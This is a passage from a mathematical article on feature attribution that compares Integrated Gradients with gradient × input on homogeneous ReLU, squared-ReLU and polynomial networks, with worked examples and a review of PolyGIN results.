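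Multiplying the average gradient by x − x′ = (3, −1) gives IG attributions of (5.4, −2.4), which sum to F(x) − F(x′) = 7 − 4 = 3. Using only the gradient at the input would give (3, −4), which sums to −1. The two methods still agree if the gradient happens to be constant between baseline and input. For example, from (3, 0) to (3, 1) both ReLUs stay on, and both methods give (0, 4).

"Zero" here means a network input of zero after any preprocessing. Image pipelines often subtract the mean brightness from each pixel, so the zero input is the average image, not a black one. Suppose network A's features came from two pixels with brightness 4 and 2, after subtracting a mean of 1 from each. The zero baseline then corresponds to the image (1, 1), and the attributions are (3, 4) as before. A black image would reach the network as (−1, −1), which is off the ray. From that baseline, the second ReLU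 is active along the whole path and the first becomes active a third of the way along, so IG gives about (1.33, 6.67). The first pixel's share of the total falls from 43 per cent to 17 per cent.

The scaling property also holds for the centred features, not for the raw brightness. Doubling the brightness from (4, 2) to (8, 4) changes the centred input from (3, 1) to (7, 3), and the output rises from 7 to 19 rather than doubling to 14.

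Ancona and colleagues scale their handwritten-digit images so that the background is −1 and the pen stroke is 1, which makes zero a grey halfway between the two. The background can therefore receive nonzero attributions, and on one of their networks IG gave high ones to the empty middle of a handwritten zero. If they had coded the background as 0, those pixels would have received zero attribution, as a blackbird's black pixels do.

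This blind spot extends to values near zero. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) reports that IG maps with a zero baseline mostly fail to highlight dark objects. Mean subtraction only moves the problem from dark pixels to pixels of average brightness. The paper considers uniform random noise as another baseline, but objects that it is also unlike the training data. On a degree-one network, noise will also almost never lie on the input's ray, so IG would again need many gradients. A better fixed baseline can't solve the underlying problem either. Ancona and colleagues point out that the baseline has to be a possible input, so a feature that happens to have the baseline value looks the same as a missing feature.

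### Other attributions with the same total

Completeness is one equation for n unknowns, so with two or more features it leaves many possible attributions. Consider

F(x) = (x₁ + x₂)² / |x|,

where |x| = √(x₁² + x₂²) is the length of the input. The numerator has degree 2 and the denominator degree 1, so F has degree 1. At (3, 4) its value is 49/5 = 9.8. The partial derivatives are

∂ᵢF(x) = 2(x₁ + x₂)/|x| − xᵢ(x₁ + x₂)²/|x|³,

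which come to 1.624 and 1.232. Gradient × input, and so IG from zero, gives (4.872, 4.928), an almost equal division.

But we can also write F as c(x₁ + x₂), where c = (x₁ + x₂)/|x|. Scaling the input doesn't change c, which equals 1.4 everywhere on this ray. If we hold c fixed at 1.4, F becomes linear and the attributions are 1.4 × (3, 4) = (4.2, 5.6). Like the gradient × input attributions, these sum to 9.8 and double when the input doubles. But gradient × input also includes each feature's effect on c, which this calculation leaves out.

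Holding a factor fixed violates implementation invariance, because the result depends on how we write the function. F also equals c²|x|. Holding c² fixed at 1.96 and differentiating |x| gives (3.528, 6.272), which splits the same 9.8 in a third way. Gradient × input uses only the derivatives of F itself, so it gives the same numbers however we write F.

More than one attribution method satisfies all six axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues compare IG with the Shapley–Shubik method from the economics of cost sharing. Shapley–Shubik changes the features one at a time from their baseline values to their input values, credits each with the resulting change in output, and averages over every possible order. Their example is min(x₁, x₂), which has degree one, at the input (1, 3). IG gives the whole output to the first feature, (1, 0), while Shapley–Shubik splits it equally, (½, ½). They call preferring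 one result to the other "somewhat subjective".

On network A, the two methods rank the features differently. Raising the first feature to 3 takes the output from 0 to 3, and then raising the second to 1 adds 4. In the opposite order, the second feature adds 2 and the first adds 5. Averaging each feature's contributions over the two orders gives (4, 3), while IG gives (3, 4).

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, work out how much the axioms do determine. They consider any method that satisfies completeness, linearity and sensitivity(b), applied to a function with continuous second derivatives. Such a function is the sum of a tangent plane and a remainder, and by linearity the method attributes the two parts separately. For the tangent plane, the axioms require that each feature gets its coefficient times its change from the baseline. If the baseline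 is zero and the tangent plane is taken at x, the full attribution is gradient × input plus whatever the method assigns to the remainder.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider inputs between 0 and 1 and methods whose attributions can't change much when the function changes little. For these, they bound the remainder's contribution to the attributions by a multiple of the function's largest curvature. A linear model has no curvature, so all these methods reduce to gradient × input on it. Taimeskhanov and Garreau take this as evidence that methods satisfying the axioms will tend to resemble gradient × input more generally.

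The bound is not useful for nonlinear degree-one functions. Their second derivatives, where they exist, have degree −1, so any curvature grows without limit towards the origin, and a ReLU network's curvature is concentrated in its kinks. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest extending the theorem to ReLU networks by smoothing the kinks and then letting the smoothed network approach the original. But the second derivative at a smoothed kink grows as the kink sharpens, so the bound also grows without limit. On network A, IG and Shapley–Shubik both satisfy the three axioms, and the remainder accounts for the whole difference between (3, 4) and (4, 3).

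## Networks without biases: cones, rays and kinks

We can work out a network's degree from its layers. Let f have degree j and g have degree k.

- Composition multiplies the degrees: g(f(αx)) = g(αʲ f(x)) = αʲᵏ g(f(x)).
- Multiplication adds them: f(αx) g(αx) = αʲ⁺ᵏ f(x) g(x).
- Addition preserves the degree if j = k. Otherwise the sum becomes αʲ f(x) + αᵏ g(x), and no single power of α factors out (unless f or g is zero everywhere).

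Degrees multiply when layers are composed. A linear map followed by a squared ReLU has degree 2, so two such layers in a row have degree 4. A stack of degree-1 layers has degree 1 at any depth.

Most of the usual layers have degree one. Fully connected and convolutional layers without biases are linear maps. An activation function that acts on one number at a time has degree one if it is proportional to its input on each side of zero. ReLU qualifies, and so does leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero. Sigmoid, tanh and GELU are curved, so they don't qualify. Average pooling replaces a group of neighbouring values with their mean, which is linear. Max pooling keeps the largest value in the group, which stays the largest when all the values are multiplied by a positive number. Hesse and colleagues prove the degree-one property for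 the qualifying activations and both kinds of pooling, and conclude that a network built from such layers has degree one once its biases are removed.

A bias is a constant, so it has degree 0, and adding it to the output of a linear map breaks the addition rule. Padding an image with a nonzero constant before a convolution acts like a bias, while padding with zeros preserves homogeneity.

A skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, satisfies the addition rule if the layer has degree one. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, exclude skip connections from their homogeneous networks, but they mean homogeneity in the weights. *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (2021) notes that convolutional networks similar to VGG can keep their first-layer biases and still be homogeneous in this sense. However, those biases break homogeneity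 in the input.

### Every region is a cone

A ReLU's pre-activation, the number that enters it, is the output of a smaller network made up of the earlier layers. Without biases, this smaller network also has degree one, so multiplying the input by a positive α multiplies every pre-activation by α. Their signs don't change, so every ReLU keeps its on or off state. Each region is therefore a cone, meaning that it contains every positive multiple of each of its points. The path from 0 to x stays in one region after leaving the origin, whereas in a network with biases it can cross several.

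Within a region, each ReLU either passes its pre-activation on unchanged or outputs zero. The network is then a chain of linear maps, so F(x) = Σᵢ gᵢxᵢ with a fixed gradient g and no intercept. The gradient can differ between regions, so the network needn't be linear overall. Network A gives 7 at (3, 1) and 8 at (1, 3), but at their sum, (4, 4), it gives 16, where a linear function would give 15.

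Network A's first ReLU switches on or off at the line x₁ + x₂ = 0, and its second at the line x₁ = 2x₂. These lines cut the plane into four wedges that meet at the origin. The wedge around the positive x₁ axis extends from the ray through (1, −1) to the ray through (2, 1). Both ReLUs are on there, and F = x₁ + 4x₂. This wedge contains (3, 1) and the whole path to it from the origin. As we move anticlockwise past the ray through (2, 1), the second ReLU turns off and F becomes 2x₁ + 2x₂. Past the ray through (−1, 1), both ReLUs are off and F = 0. Past the ray through (−2, −1), only the second ReLU is on, and F = −x₁ + 2x₂ up to the ray through (1, −1). Neighbouring formulas agree on the ray they share. At (2, 1), for example, x₁ + 4x₂ and 2x₁ + 2x₂ both equal 6.

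A first layer of ten ReLUs with two inputs and no biases divides the plane into at most 20 wedges. Biases can shift the ten boundary lines off the origin, and the lines can then create 56 regions. In deeper networks, the boundary of a later ReLU can bend where it meets the boundary of an earlier one. Without biases, the later boundary still consists of rays from the origin, because a pre-activation that is zero at x is also zero at every positive multiple of x.

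Since the path from zero stays in one cone, gradient × input should match IG on real networks without biases. Hesse and colleagues tested this on ImageNet photographs. The mean relative difference between gradient × input and numerical IG was 1.2 per cent for AlexNet, 0.4 per cent for VGG16 and 0.0 per cent for a variant of ResNet-50. With biases, the differences for the same architectures were 79.0, 97.8 and 93.8 per cent. They attribute the small differences without biases to the numerical approximation of the integral. On a degree-one network that approximation is exact unless it samples the origin, so these differences presumably come from sampling the origin or from rounding.

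The set of images that the network assigns to a given class is also a cone, because scaling the input multiplies every logit by the same factor and the largest logit stays the largest. Hesse and colleagues checked this by reducing the contrast of the photographs. Accuracy fell sharply for an ordinary AlexNet but didn't change for the version without biases. The softmax probabilities, however, become more even as the logits shrink.

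### Inputs on a boundary

In a network without biases, if a ReLU receives exactly zero at x, it receives zero at every point on the path from the origin to x. A path from the origin either lies on a boundary for its whole length or meets none after leaving the origin. If it lies on a boundary where F has a kink, the gradient that IG should average doesn't exist anywhere on the path. With biases, a path usually crosses a boundary at a single point, which doesn't affect the integral.

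Lundstrom and colleagues define IG only when the partial derivatives exist at almost every point of the path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, keep this condition for networks that combine ReLUs with smooth layers. They give max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1) with a zero baseline as an example where it fails. The path runs along the diagonal, where the inputs are equal and neither partial derivative exists, so IG is undefined. For a degree-one function, the partial derivatives exist either at every positive multiple of x or at none of them, so IG from zero is defined at exactly the same inputs as gradient × input.

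The boundaries occupy no volume in the input space, so an input drawn at random from a continuous distribution almost never lies on one, but real data can. If part of an image is exactly zero, every first-layer ReLU whose inputs all come from that part receives zero. This is harmless, because only the derivatives with respect to the zero pixels may be undefined, and both methods multiply those by zero. Ties between non-zero values can matter. Inside an area of uniform colour, a convolution gives the same value at neighbouring positions, so max pooling must select one of several equal values that come from different pixels.

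Attributions exist near a boundary but can change abruptly there. The inputs (2.01, 1) and (1.99, 1) lie on opposite sides of network A's ray through (2, 1). Their outputs are close, at 6.01 and 5.98, but their attributions are (2.01, 4) and (3.98, 2). The integral in IG often softens such jumps, because a small change in the input usually alters only a small part of the path. On a degree-one network with a zero baseline, the whole path moves from one cone to the other at once, so the integral does not soften the jump. Lundstrom and colleagues warn more generally that IG can be hypersensitive to the input on a common class of functions.

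### Euler's identity at a kink

Where the gradient doesn't exist, we can use a set of nearby gradients in its place. Suppose F is locally Lipschitz, meaning that its steepness is bounded around every point. Then F is differentiable at almost every point. Along a sequence of these points that converges to x, the gradients may also converge. The Clarke subdifferential of F at x consists of all limits obtained this way and all their weighted averages. Its members are called Clarke subgradients.

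For ReLU at zero, the Clarke subgradients are the numbers from 0 to 1. For network A at (2, 1), they are the points on the line segment whose endpoints, (1, 4) and (2, 2), are the network's gradients on the two neighbouring cones. Where F is continuously differentiable, the gradient is the only Clarke subgradient.

Euler's identity holds for all of them. If F has degree k and h is any Clarke subgradient at x, then

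Σᵢ xᵢhᵢ = k F(x).

Ji and Telgarsky prove this for any locally Lipschitz function F that is positively homogeneous of degree k > 0. At any point y near x where F is differentiable, Euler's identity Σᵢ yᵢ ∂F(y)/∂yᵢ = kF(y) holds. As y approaches x and the gradient at y approaches a limit h, the left side tends to Σᵢ xᵢhᵢ and the right side tends to kF(x), because F is continuous. So Σᵢ xᵢhᵢ = kF(x) for every limiting gradient h, and the same holds for any weighted average of these gradients.

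Lyu and Li prove the identity by following F along the ray through x. Their proof also assumes that F admits a chain rule, meaning that along any reasonable path, at almost every moment, each Clarke subgradient gives the correct rate of change of F. Applied to the ray, the chain rule gives Σᵢ xᵢhᵢ = kαᵏ⁻¹F(x) for every subgradient h at αx, for almost every α. They then pick one such α and scale the result back to x. They cite earlier work showing that almost every network in use admits a chain rule, but Ji and Telgarsky prove Euler's identity without assuming one.

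The scaling step uses another of Lyu and Li's results, that the Clarke subgradients at αx are those at x multiplied by αᵏ⁻¹. At degree one, every point on the ray therefore has the same set of subgradients. If we choose one subgradient and use it along the whole path, IG equals gradient × input even at a kink. For network A at (2, 1), the possible attributions range from (2, 4) through (3, 3) to (4, 2). They all sum to the output, 6, so we can't use completeness to choose between them.

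### What software computes at a kink

Deep-learning software calculates gradients by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule one layer at a time. The usual slope of 0 for a ReLU that receives exactly zero can give the wrong gradient even where F itself has no kink. Take

F(x) = x₁ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z for every z, this is the linear function 2x₁ − x₂. Its gradient is (2, −1) everywhere, so the correct attributions at (1, 1) are (2, −1). But at (1, 1) the input to both ReLUs is 0. The software assigns both a slope of 0 and returns the gradient of the remaining term, x₁, which is (1, 0). The resulting attributions, (1, 0), sum to the correct output of 1, but they don't show that the second feature lowers the output.

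Numerical IG makes the same error. Every sample on the path has the form (α, α), so both ReLUs always receive zero and the average gradient is (1, 0) for any number of steps. Comparing the sum of the attributions with F(x) − F(0) doesn't reveal the error, because the sum is right. Moving the input slightly off the boundary reveals it. At (1.001, 1) the first ReLU is on and the second is off, and the software returns the correct gradient, (2, −1). At a real kink, such as network A's at (2, 1), the same test gives the gradient of whichever cone the input moves into.

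Gradient × input as software computes it is complete at every input of a ReLU network without biases, including inputs on a boundary. Whatever slope s the software uses at zero, ReLU(0) = 0 = s × 0, so each ReLU's output at a given input is its pre-activation times its slope. Because there are no biases, the network has the same output at that input as a linear network with those slopes held fixed. Backpropagation returns the coefficients of this linear network, and multiplying them by the input features and adding up the products gives F(x).

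Choosing a different slope at zero doesn't solve the problem in general. For the function above, a slope of s gives the gradient (1 + 2s, −2s), which is correct only if s = ½. Now consider

G(x) = x₁ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − x₂)).

The outer ReLU in the last term has no effect because its input is never negative, so G(x) = x₁ and the correct gradient is (1, 0). At (1, 1) the software calculates (1 + s − s², s² − s). This is correct for s = 0 and s = 1 but not for s = ½, so no single slope works for both functions.

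At real kinks, the result can also depend on how the programmer wrote the function. For example, the maximum of two numbers can be written as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) or as x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If ReLU's slope at zero is set to 0, the first formula gives the attributions (0, 1) at the point (1, 1), and the second gives (1, 0). This violates implementation invariance. It also violates symmetry preservation, because two interchangeable features with equal values get different attributions.

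In *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning*, Bolte and Pauwels (2019) developed a theory of derivatives that covers such cases. A rule that assigns a set of vectors to each point is a conservative field for F if integrating it along any path from 0 to x gives F(x) − F(0), whichever vector we take from the set at each point. A function can have many conservative fields. If it has any, the Clarke subdifferential is the smallest one whose sets are convex. Bolte and Pauwels prove that automatic differentiation, which includes backpropagation, also yields conservative fields.

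This extends completeness to networks with biases. If the software's gradients come from a conservative field, IG calculated from them is complete on any path, even one that runs along a kink (apart from the error of replacing the integral with a sum). Bolte and Pauwels also prove that a conservative field contains only the ordinary gradient at almost every input, so the software's gradient is correct almost everywhere. But a path has no volume in two or more dimensions, so the gradient can still be wrong at every point on one, as it is for F on the diagonal.

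Backpropagation can return a vector that is not a Clarke subgradient. At (1, 1) the function F is smooth and its only Clarke subgradient is (2, −1), but the software returns (1, 0). *Embedding principle of homogeneous neural network for classification problem* (2025) assumes that the chain rules for Clarke subdifferentials hold wherever backpropagation needs them. As the example shows, a network can violate this assumption even where its output is smooth.

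### Smoothing the kinks

We could also try to define IG at a kink by smoothing the network first. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn replace each ReLU with the softplus function ln(1 + eᶜᶻ)/c, which approaches ReLU(z) as c grows. They prove that IG on the smoothed network then approaches IG on the original if, at almost every point of the path, the original network is smooth nearby and the smoothed network's gradients converge to the original's. They also show that almost every point of the input space has these properties.

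On network A, the condition holds for the path from zero to (3, 1). The smoothed network's attributions are about (3.10, 3.83) with c = 10 and about (3.01, 3.98) with c = 100, close to the exact (3, 4). The error comes mainly from the part of the path near the origin, where the pre-activations are small and softplus differs noticeably from ReLU.

The theorem justifies ignoring isolated kinks, since smoothing them away leads to the same attributions. It doesn't cover paths that run along a kink, but smoothing can still give an answer there, sometimes a sensible one. For example, softplus has a slope of ½ at zero for every c, so the maximum written as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) gets the attributions (½, ½) at (1, 1). This is the only complete attribution that treats the two equal features alike. Smoothing also gives the function F its correct attributions, (2, −1).

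But the limit can depend on how we write the network. Suppose we write the maximum as x₂ + ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − x₂)), with a redundant second ReLU. When x₁ = x₂, the inner softplus returns (ln 2)/c instead of zero, where the outer softplus has a slope of ⅔. The combined slope is ½ × ⅔ = ⅓ for every c, so the attributions are also (⅓, ⅔) in the limit. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also give several sets of axioms that only IG satisfies. For ReLU networks, these results apply only where IG is defined, so they don't determine how to divide the output when the inputs are equal.

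## Higher and mixed degrees

Suppose we replace the two ReLUs in network A with squared ReLUs, which output ReLU(z)². The network becomes

F(x) = 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂)² − ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂)²,

and its degree rises from 1 to 2. At (3, 1) the units still receive 4 and 1, so the output is 2 × 16 − 1 = 31. The gradient there is (14, 20), and gradient × input gives (42, 20). These attributions sum to 62, twice the output, as Euler's identity says they must. IG from zero has to sum to 31, so the two methods can no longer agree. They come close to agreeing, though: IG gives (21, 10), exactly half of each number.

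### Dividing by the degree

The factor of one half comes from the way the gradient grows along the path. For a function of degree k, ∂ᵢF(αx) = αᵏ⁻¹ ∂ᵢF(x), so the IG integral becomes

IGᵢ(x) = xᵢ ∂ᵢF(x) ∫₀¹ αᵏ⁻¹ dα = (1/k) xᵢ ∂ᵢF(x).

On the squared network the gradient starts at zero and grows in proportion to α, so its average is half its final value.

Hesse and colleagues state this rule for k ≥ 1, but their proof works for every positive k. When k is between 0 and 1 the gradient is infinite at the origin, yet the area under it is still finite. Take √(x₁ + x₂), which has degree ½, at (3, 1). The output is 2 and gradient × input gives (0.75, 0.25). Dividing by ½ gives the IG attributions, (1.5, 0.5), which sum to 2. The formula is especially useful here because the numerical integral converges slowly: with 100 evenly spaced steps the attributions still sum to only 1.86. (At k = 0 the integral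 generally diverges, which will matter for normalisation layers.)

Since k is the same for every feature, dividing by it changes neither the ranking of the features nor any feature's share of the total. A heat map normalised to a fixed colour range therefore looks identical under the two methods. But the factor matters if we want to read an attribution in units of the output or compare attributions between networks of different degrees.

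We don't need to know k in advance. The gradient × input attributions sum to kF(x), so k is their sum divided by the output, provided the output isn't zero. For the squared network that is 62/31 = 2. Equivalently, we can rescale the attributions so that they sum to F(x). Attributions from a coarse numerical integral are also proportional to the exact ones. With ten steps, the squared network's attributions are (23.1, 11), each 10 per cent too high, so their shares of the total are exact.

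Like squared ReLU, two other common units have degree 2. A bilinear unit multiplies two linear functions of its input, (u·x)(v·x), and a ReLU-gated unit multiplies ReLU(u·x) by v·x. Each factor has degree 1, and the degrees add. A gate that uses a sigmoid has no degree. Because composition multiplies degrees, L layers of degree-2 units in a row have degree 2ᴸ, which is 8 for three layers and 1,024 for ten. With ten layers, gradient × input would overstate every attribution about a thousandfold, and brightening an image by 1 per cent would multiply the logit by about 27,000. Such a network would be hard to train as it stands, and adding skip connections, a usual remedy, would leave it without a single degree.

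### Mixed degrees

With a skip connection around it, a degree-two block outputs a sum of parts of degrees 1 and 2, which has no degree of its own. But attribution is linear, so we can apply the rule to each part. If F = Σₖ Fₖ, where Fₖ has degree k > 0, then

IGᵢ(x) = Σₖ (1/k) xᵢ ∂ᵢFₖ(x).

Gradient × input adds up the same terms without the factors 1/k, so it gives too much weight to the parts of high degree. For example, let

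F(x) = 5x₁ + 2x₂ + x₁² + 3x₂²

at (1, 1), where the output is 11. The gradient is (7, 8), and so is gradient × input. For IG, the linear part contributes (5, 2) and the quadratic part contributes half of (2, 6), for a total of (6, 5). The two methods now disagree about which feature matters more.

Multiplying (7, 8) by a constant cannot give (6, 5). If we rescale (7, 8) to sum to 11, we get about (5.13, 5.87), which is complete but still ranks the features differently from IG. Rescaling makes any attribution with a non-zero total look complete, so a user who rescales can no longer use completeness as a check, and gains nothing unless the network has a single degree.

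Whether the two methods disagree depends on the size of the input. At (t, t), the linear part dominates when t is small, and both methods rank the first feature higher. The quadratic part dominates when t is large, and both rank the second higher. The ranking switches at t = 0.75 for gradient × input and at t = 1.5 for IG, so the methods disagree between those values.

Skip connections around several bilinear blocks produce more degrees. The first block's output mixes degrees 1 and 2. The second block squares that mixture, which adds degrees 3 and 4. After L blocks, the degrees run from 1 to 2ᴸ. We can still split the network into parts by degree and divide each part's gradient times input by its degree, but finding the parts is a separate problem.

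Splitting by degree can fail when the network has ReLUs, because a ReLU in the second block receives a mixture of degrees and the sign of its input can change along the ray. For example, on the path from zero to (2, 1), the input to ReLU(x₁² − x₂) is 4α² − α, so the ReLU is off for the first quarter of the path and on after that. Near (2, 1) the function is x₁² − x₂, and dividing each term's gradient times input by its degree gives (4, −1). Integrating only over the part of the path where the ReLU is on gives the correct IG attributions, (3.75, −0.75). Both sum to the output, 3, so checking completeness again doesn't catch the mistake.

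### Two identities for smooth networks

Even when F has no degree, gradient × input and IG are related. Write R for the radial derivative of F,

R(x) = Σⱼ xⱼ ∂ⱼF(x).

If F has continuous second derivatives, gradient × input of F is IG, from zero, of R. To prove this, differentiate R in xᵢ and evaluate the result at αx:

∂ᵢR(αx) = ∂ᵢF(αx) + α Σⱼ xⱼ ∂ⱼ∂ᵢF(αx).

The right-hand side is the derivative of α ∂ᵢF(αx) with respect to α. Its integral from 0 to 1 is therefore ∂ᵢF(x) − 0, and multiplying by xᵢ gives

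IGᵢ of R = xᵢ ∂ᵢF(x).

So on a smooth network, gradient × input is always a complete attribution of R, the rate at which the output grows as the whole input scales up. For a network of degree k, R is kF, and the identity reduces to the 1/k rule. In the mixed example, R is 5x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₁² + 6x₂², which equals 15 at (1, 1), and the IG attributions of R are (7, 8). For a saturated network, R can be close to zero while F is large, and the small attributions are correct for R.

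The second identity goes the other way and expresses IG as gradient × input of some other function. That function is

G(x) = ∫₀¹ [F(αx) − F(0)] / α dα.

Differentiating F(αx) in xᵢ produces a factor of α, which cancels the α in the denominator:

∂ᵢG(x) = ∫₀¹ ∂ᵢF(αx) dα.

Multiplying by xᵢ gives xᵢ ∂ᵢG(x) = IGᵢ(x), so the average gradient that IG uses is the gradient of G. If F is a sum of parts Fₖ, each homogeneous of degree k, then G is the sum of the Fₖ/k. In the mixed example, G = 5x₁ + 2x₂ + ½x₁² + (3/2)x₂², and its gradient at (1, 1) is (6, 5).

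G also satisfies Σᵢ xᵢ ∂ᵢG(x) = F(x) − F(0), which is completeness. The radial derivative of G therefore equals F, up to the constant F(0).

The second identity still holds when F has kinks, but the first can fail. For the saturating function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), R equals x below 1 and drops to 0 above it. At x = 2, gradient × input gives 0, but IG applied to R gives 1 because averaging the slopes of R misses the drop, so the first identity fails. G is x below 1 and 1 + ln x above it, and has no kink. Its slope at 2 is ½, which gives the correct attribution of 2 × ½ = 1. The second identity needs F to be differentiable only at almost every point of the path, provided its slopes stay bounded.

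The first identity also tells us how far apart the two methods are on a network that is only roughly homogeneous. Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, point out that the blocks of modern networks are often not exactly homogeneous. They call a block ε-approximately homogeneous of degree k if, throughout a region, its radial derivative differs from k times its output by at most ε. They use this condition to bound how much a trained network's predictions vary around its training examples, but it bears on attribution too. Let E = R − kF be the difference for a whole smooth network. Then R = kF + E, and by linearity

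xᵢ ∂ᵢF(x) = k IGᵢ(x) + IGᵢ of E.

The error in the 1/k rule is the IG attribution of E, divided by k. If |E| never exceeds a small ε, the total error summed over features is small. The error for a single feature can still be large, because a function can be small everywhere and have steep slopes whose contributions to different features cancel. We would need a bound on the gradient of E to guarantee a small error for each feature.

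### The potential of a game

The function G has a counterpart in game theory. In a cooperative game, every set of players has a worth, and the Shapley value, which underlies the Shapley–Shubik method, divides the worth of the full set among the players. Hart and Mas-Colell (1989) showed that we can summarise each game in one number, its potential, as *Random partitions, potential, value, and externalities* (2024) recounts. The empty game has potential zero, and a player's Shapley value is the amount by which the potential falls when that player leaves. These amounts must add up to the worth of the full set, and this requirement determines each game's potential from those of smaller games.

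Take the original network A at (3, 1), with the two features as players and absent features set to zero. The first feature alone is worth F(3, 0) = 3, the second alone is worth F(0, 1) = 2, and together they are worth 7. The potential of a one-player game equals its worth. If P is the potential of the full game, then (P − 2) + (P − 3) = 7, so P = 6. The Shapley values are therefore 6 − 2 = 4 and 6 − 3 = 3, which match the earlier Shapley–Shubik result.

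We can also calculate P as an average over coalition sizes. For each size, we divide the average worth of the coalitions by the fraction of the players each one contains, and then we average the results. Coalitions of one have an average worth of 2.5, and 2.5 divided by ½ is 5. The full set has a worth of 7, and 7 divided by 1 is 7. P is the average of 5 and 7, which is 6.

G has the same form, with F(αx) − F(0) as the worth and α as the fraction. If we cut each feature into many small equal pieces and treat each piece as a player, a random coalition with a fraction α of the pieces contains about that fraction of each feature. Its worth is therefore about F(αx) − F(0), and the average worth over coalition sizes approaches the integral that defines G. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which estimates Shapley values for networks whose inputs are functions, presents the corresponding limit theorem for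 the attributions. Under suitable conditions, the Shapley values of finer and finer finite games converge to the Aumann–Shapley value, which for finitely many features is IG.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn list two works, from 1988 and 2004, that characterise the Aumann–Shapley method through a potential. G can be viewed as a potential in the same way. When F has degree one, G = F, so the network is its own potential, and differentiating it once is enough to compute the attributions.

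### Polynomial networks

Networks built from bilinear units, linear maps and skip connections compute polynomials, and for polynomials we can write the attributions down term by term. Consider the single term x₁x₂. Gradient × input gives each feature the whole product, because xᵢ ∂ᵢ(x₁x₂) = x₁x₂ for both. The product has degree 2, so IG halves this and gives each feature half. In general, let a term contain x₁ to the power m₁, x₂ to the power m₂ and so on, with powers that sum to m. Then

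- gradient × input gives feature i the value of the term times mᵢ, and
- IG gives feature i the value of the term times mᵢ/m.

IG thus divides a term among its features in proportion to their powers. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn illustrate this with x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ at (2, 2), where the output is 2¹⁰¹. IG gives the first feature 100/101 of the output and the second 1/101. The Shapley value splits the output equally, because setting either feature to zero makes the product zero. They consider IG's division more equitable, since x₁ appears as a factor 100 times. With another baseline x′, the same rule applies to powers of xᵢ − x′ᵢ.

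They also prove that IG is the only attribution method for analytic functions that satisfies both this rule and a continuity condition. The condition requires the attributions for a function's Taylor polynomials around the baseline to converge to the attributions for the function. That works only if the polynomials themselves converge all the way to the input, which isn't true of every analytic function. The Taylor series of a sigmoid around zero, for example, converges only for arguments between −π and π. IG itself violates the condition beyond that range, so the theorem seems to need a restriction to functions whose Taylor series converge on the whole domain.

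Polynomials also simplify the integral. If F has degree at most 2, each partial derivative along the path is a constant plus a multiple of α. The average of such a function is its value in the middle, so one gradient at half the input suffices:

IGᵢ(x) = xᵢ ∂ᵢF(x/2).

In the mixed example, the gradient at (½, ½) is (6, 5), which matches the IG attributions at (1, 1). The formula also explains why IG changed its ranking at exactly twice the value of t at which gradient × input did. The formula holds for any sum of parts of degree 1 and 2, whether or not they are polynomials, so it covers a single squared-ReLU or ReLU-gated layer with a skip connection around it. For a quadratic polynomial, we can use any baseline if we take the gradient halfway between the baseline and the input.

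Polynomials of higher degree need more points. Gauss–Legendre quadrature is a numerical integration method that chooses the positions and weights of m points to integrate every polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1 exactly. With m = 1 it is the midpoint formula. With m = 2 the points are at α ≈ 0.211 and 0.789 and have equal weights. For x₁³x₂ at (1, 1), the first partial derivative along the path is 3α³. Its values at the two points average 0.75, which matches the rule for powers. Averaging it over ten evenly spaced points, the last at the input, gives 0.91.

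Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed a graph neural network, PolyGIN, around this fact in *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs*. It takes a graph, such as a molecule, and updates a list of numbers for each node in a series of blocks. Each block adds the numbers of a node's neighbours to a multiple of the node's own, then applies a linear map, a learned rescaling, the activation z + θz² and another linear map. Only the activation is nonlinear, and it at most doubles the degree. After L blocks, the output is therefore a polynomial of degree at most 2ᴸ. Its gradient along any straight path has degree at most 2ᴸ − 1, so 2ᴸ⁻¹ Gauss–Legendre points give IG exactly.

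The activation z + θz² is a skip connection around a squaring unit, so PolyGIN has terms of different degrees, and no single rescaling of gradient × input would give its integrated gradients. The four-block PolyGIN has maximum degree 16, and eight gradients are enough to compute its integrated gradients exactly from any baseline. A stack of four pure squaring layers would have the same maximum degree but would need only one gradient from a zero baseline.

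Feng and colleagues tested the four-block network. With eight points, the gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in output fell to the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic, as the theory predicts. The standard, trapezoidal and Simpson's rules left visible gaps at small numbers of points. On five benchmarks, PolyGIN's accuracy was close to that of GIN, the network it modifies:

| Benchmark | GIN accuracy (%) | PolyGIN accuracy (%) | Training epochs, GIN / PolyGIN |
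|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 97.29 | 96.43 | 4,000 / 9,000 |
| BBBP | 89.90 | 89.85 | 500 / 1,000 |
| BACE | 83.62 | 84.34 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Graph-SST2 | 90.95 | 90.23 | 20 / 20 |
| Mutagenicity | 81.78 | 80.98 | 100 / 800 |

The losses are under one percentage point, though PolyGIN trained for at least twice as many epochs on three of the five.

Feng and colleagues also report that their framework selects nodes that affect the prediction more than those chosen by five other methods, including IG with 50 points. But when they ran ordinary IG on the same trained PolyGIN networks, its scores were nearly identical to those of the exact version. This is expected because both calculate the same attribution. The advantages of the exact formula are therefore that it needs eight gradients instead of 50 and has no integration error.

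That benefit shrinks with depth. Seven blocks need 64 points. Ten need 512, which is more than the 20 to 300 steps that Sundararajan and colleagues found usually sufficient for an ordinary approximation. Feng and colleagues warn that repeated squaring can make the numbers inside the network grow, and that the learned rescaling doesn't guarantee stability at arbitrary depth. Their guarantee excludes ReLUs and attention. It also excludes the softmax, so they attribute the logit.

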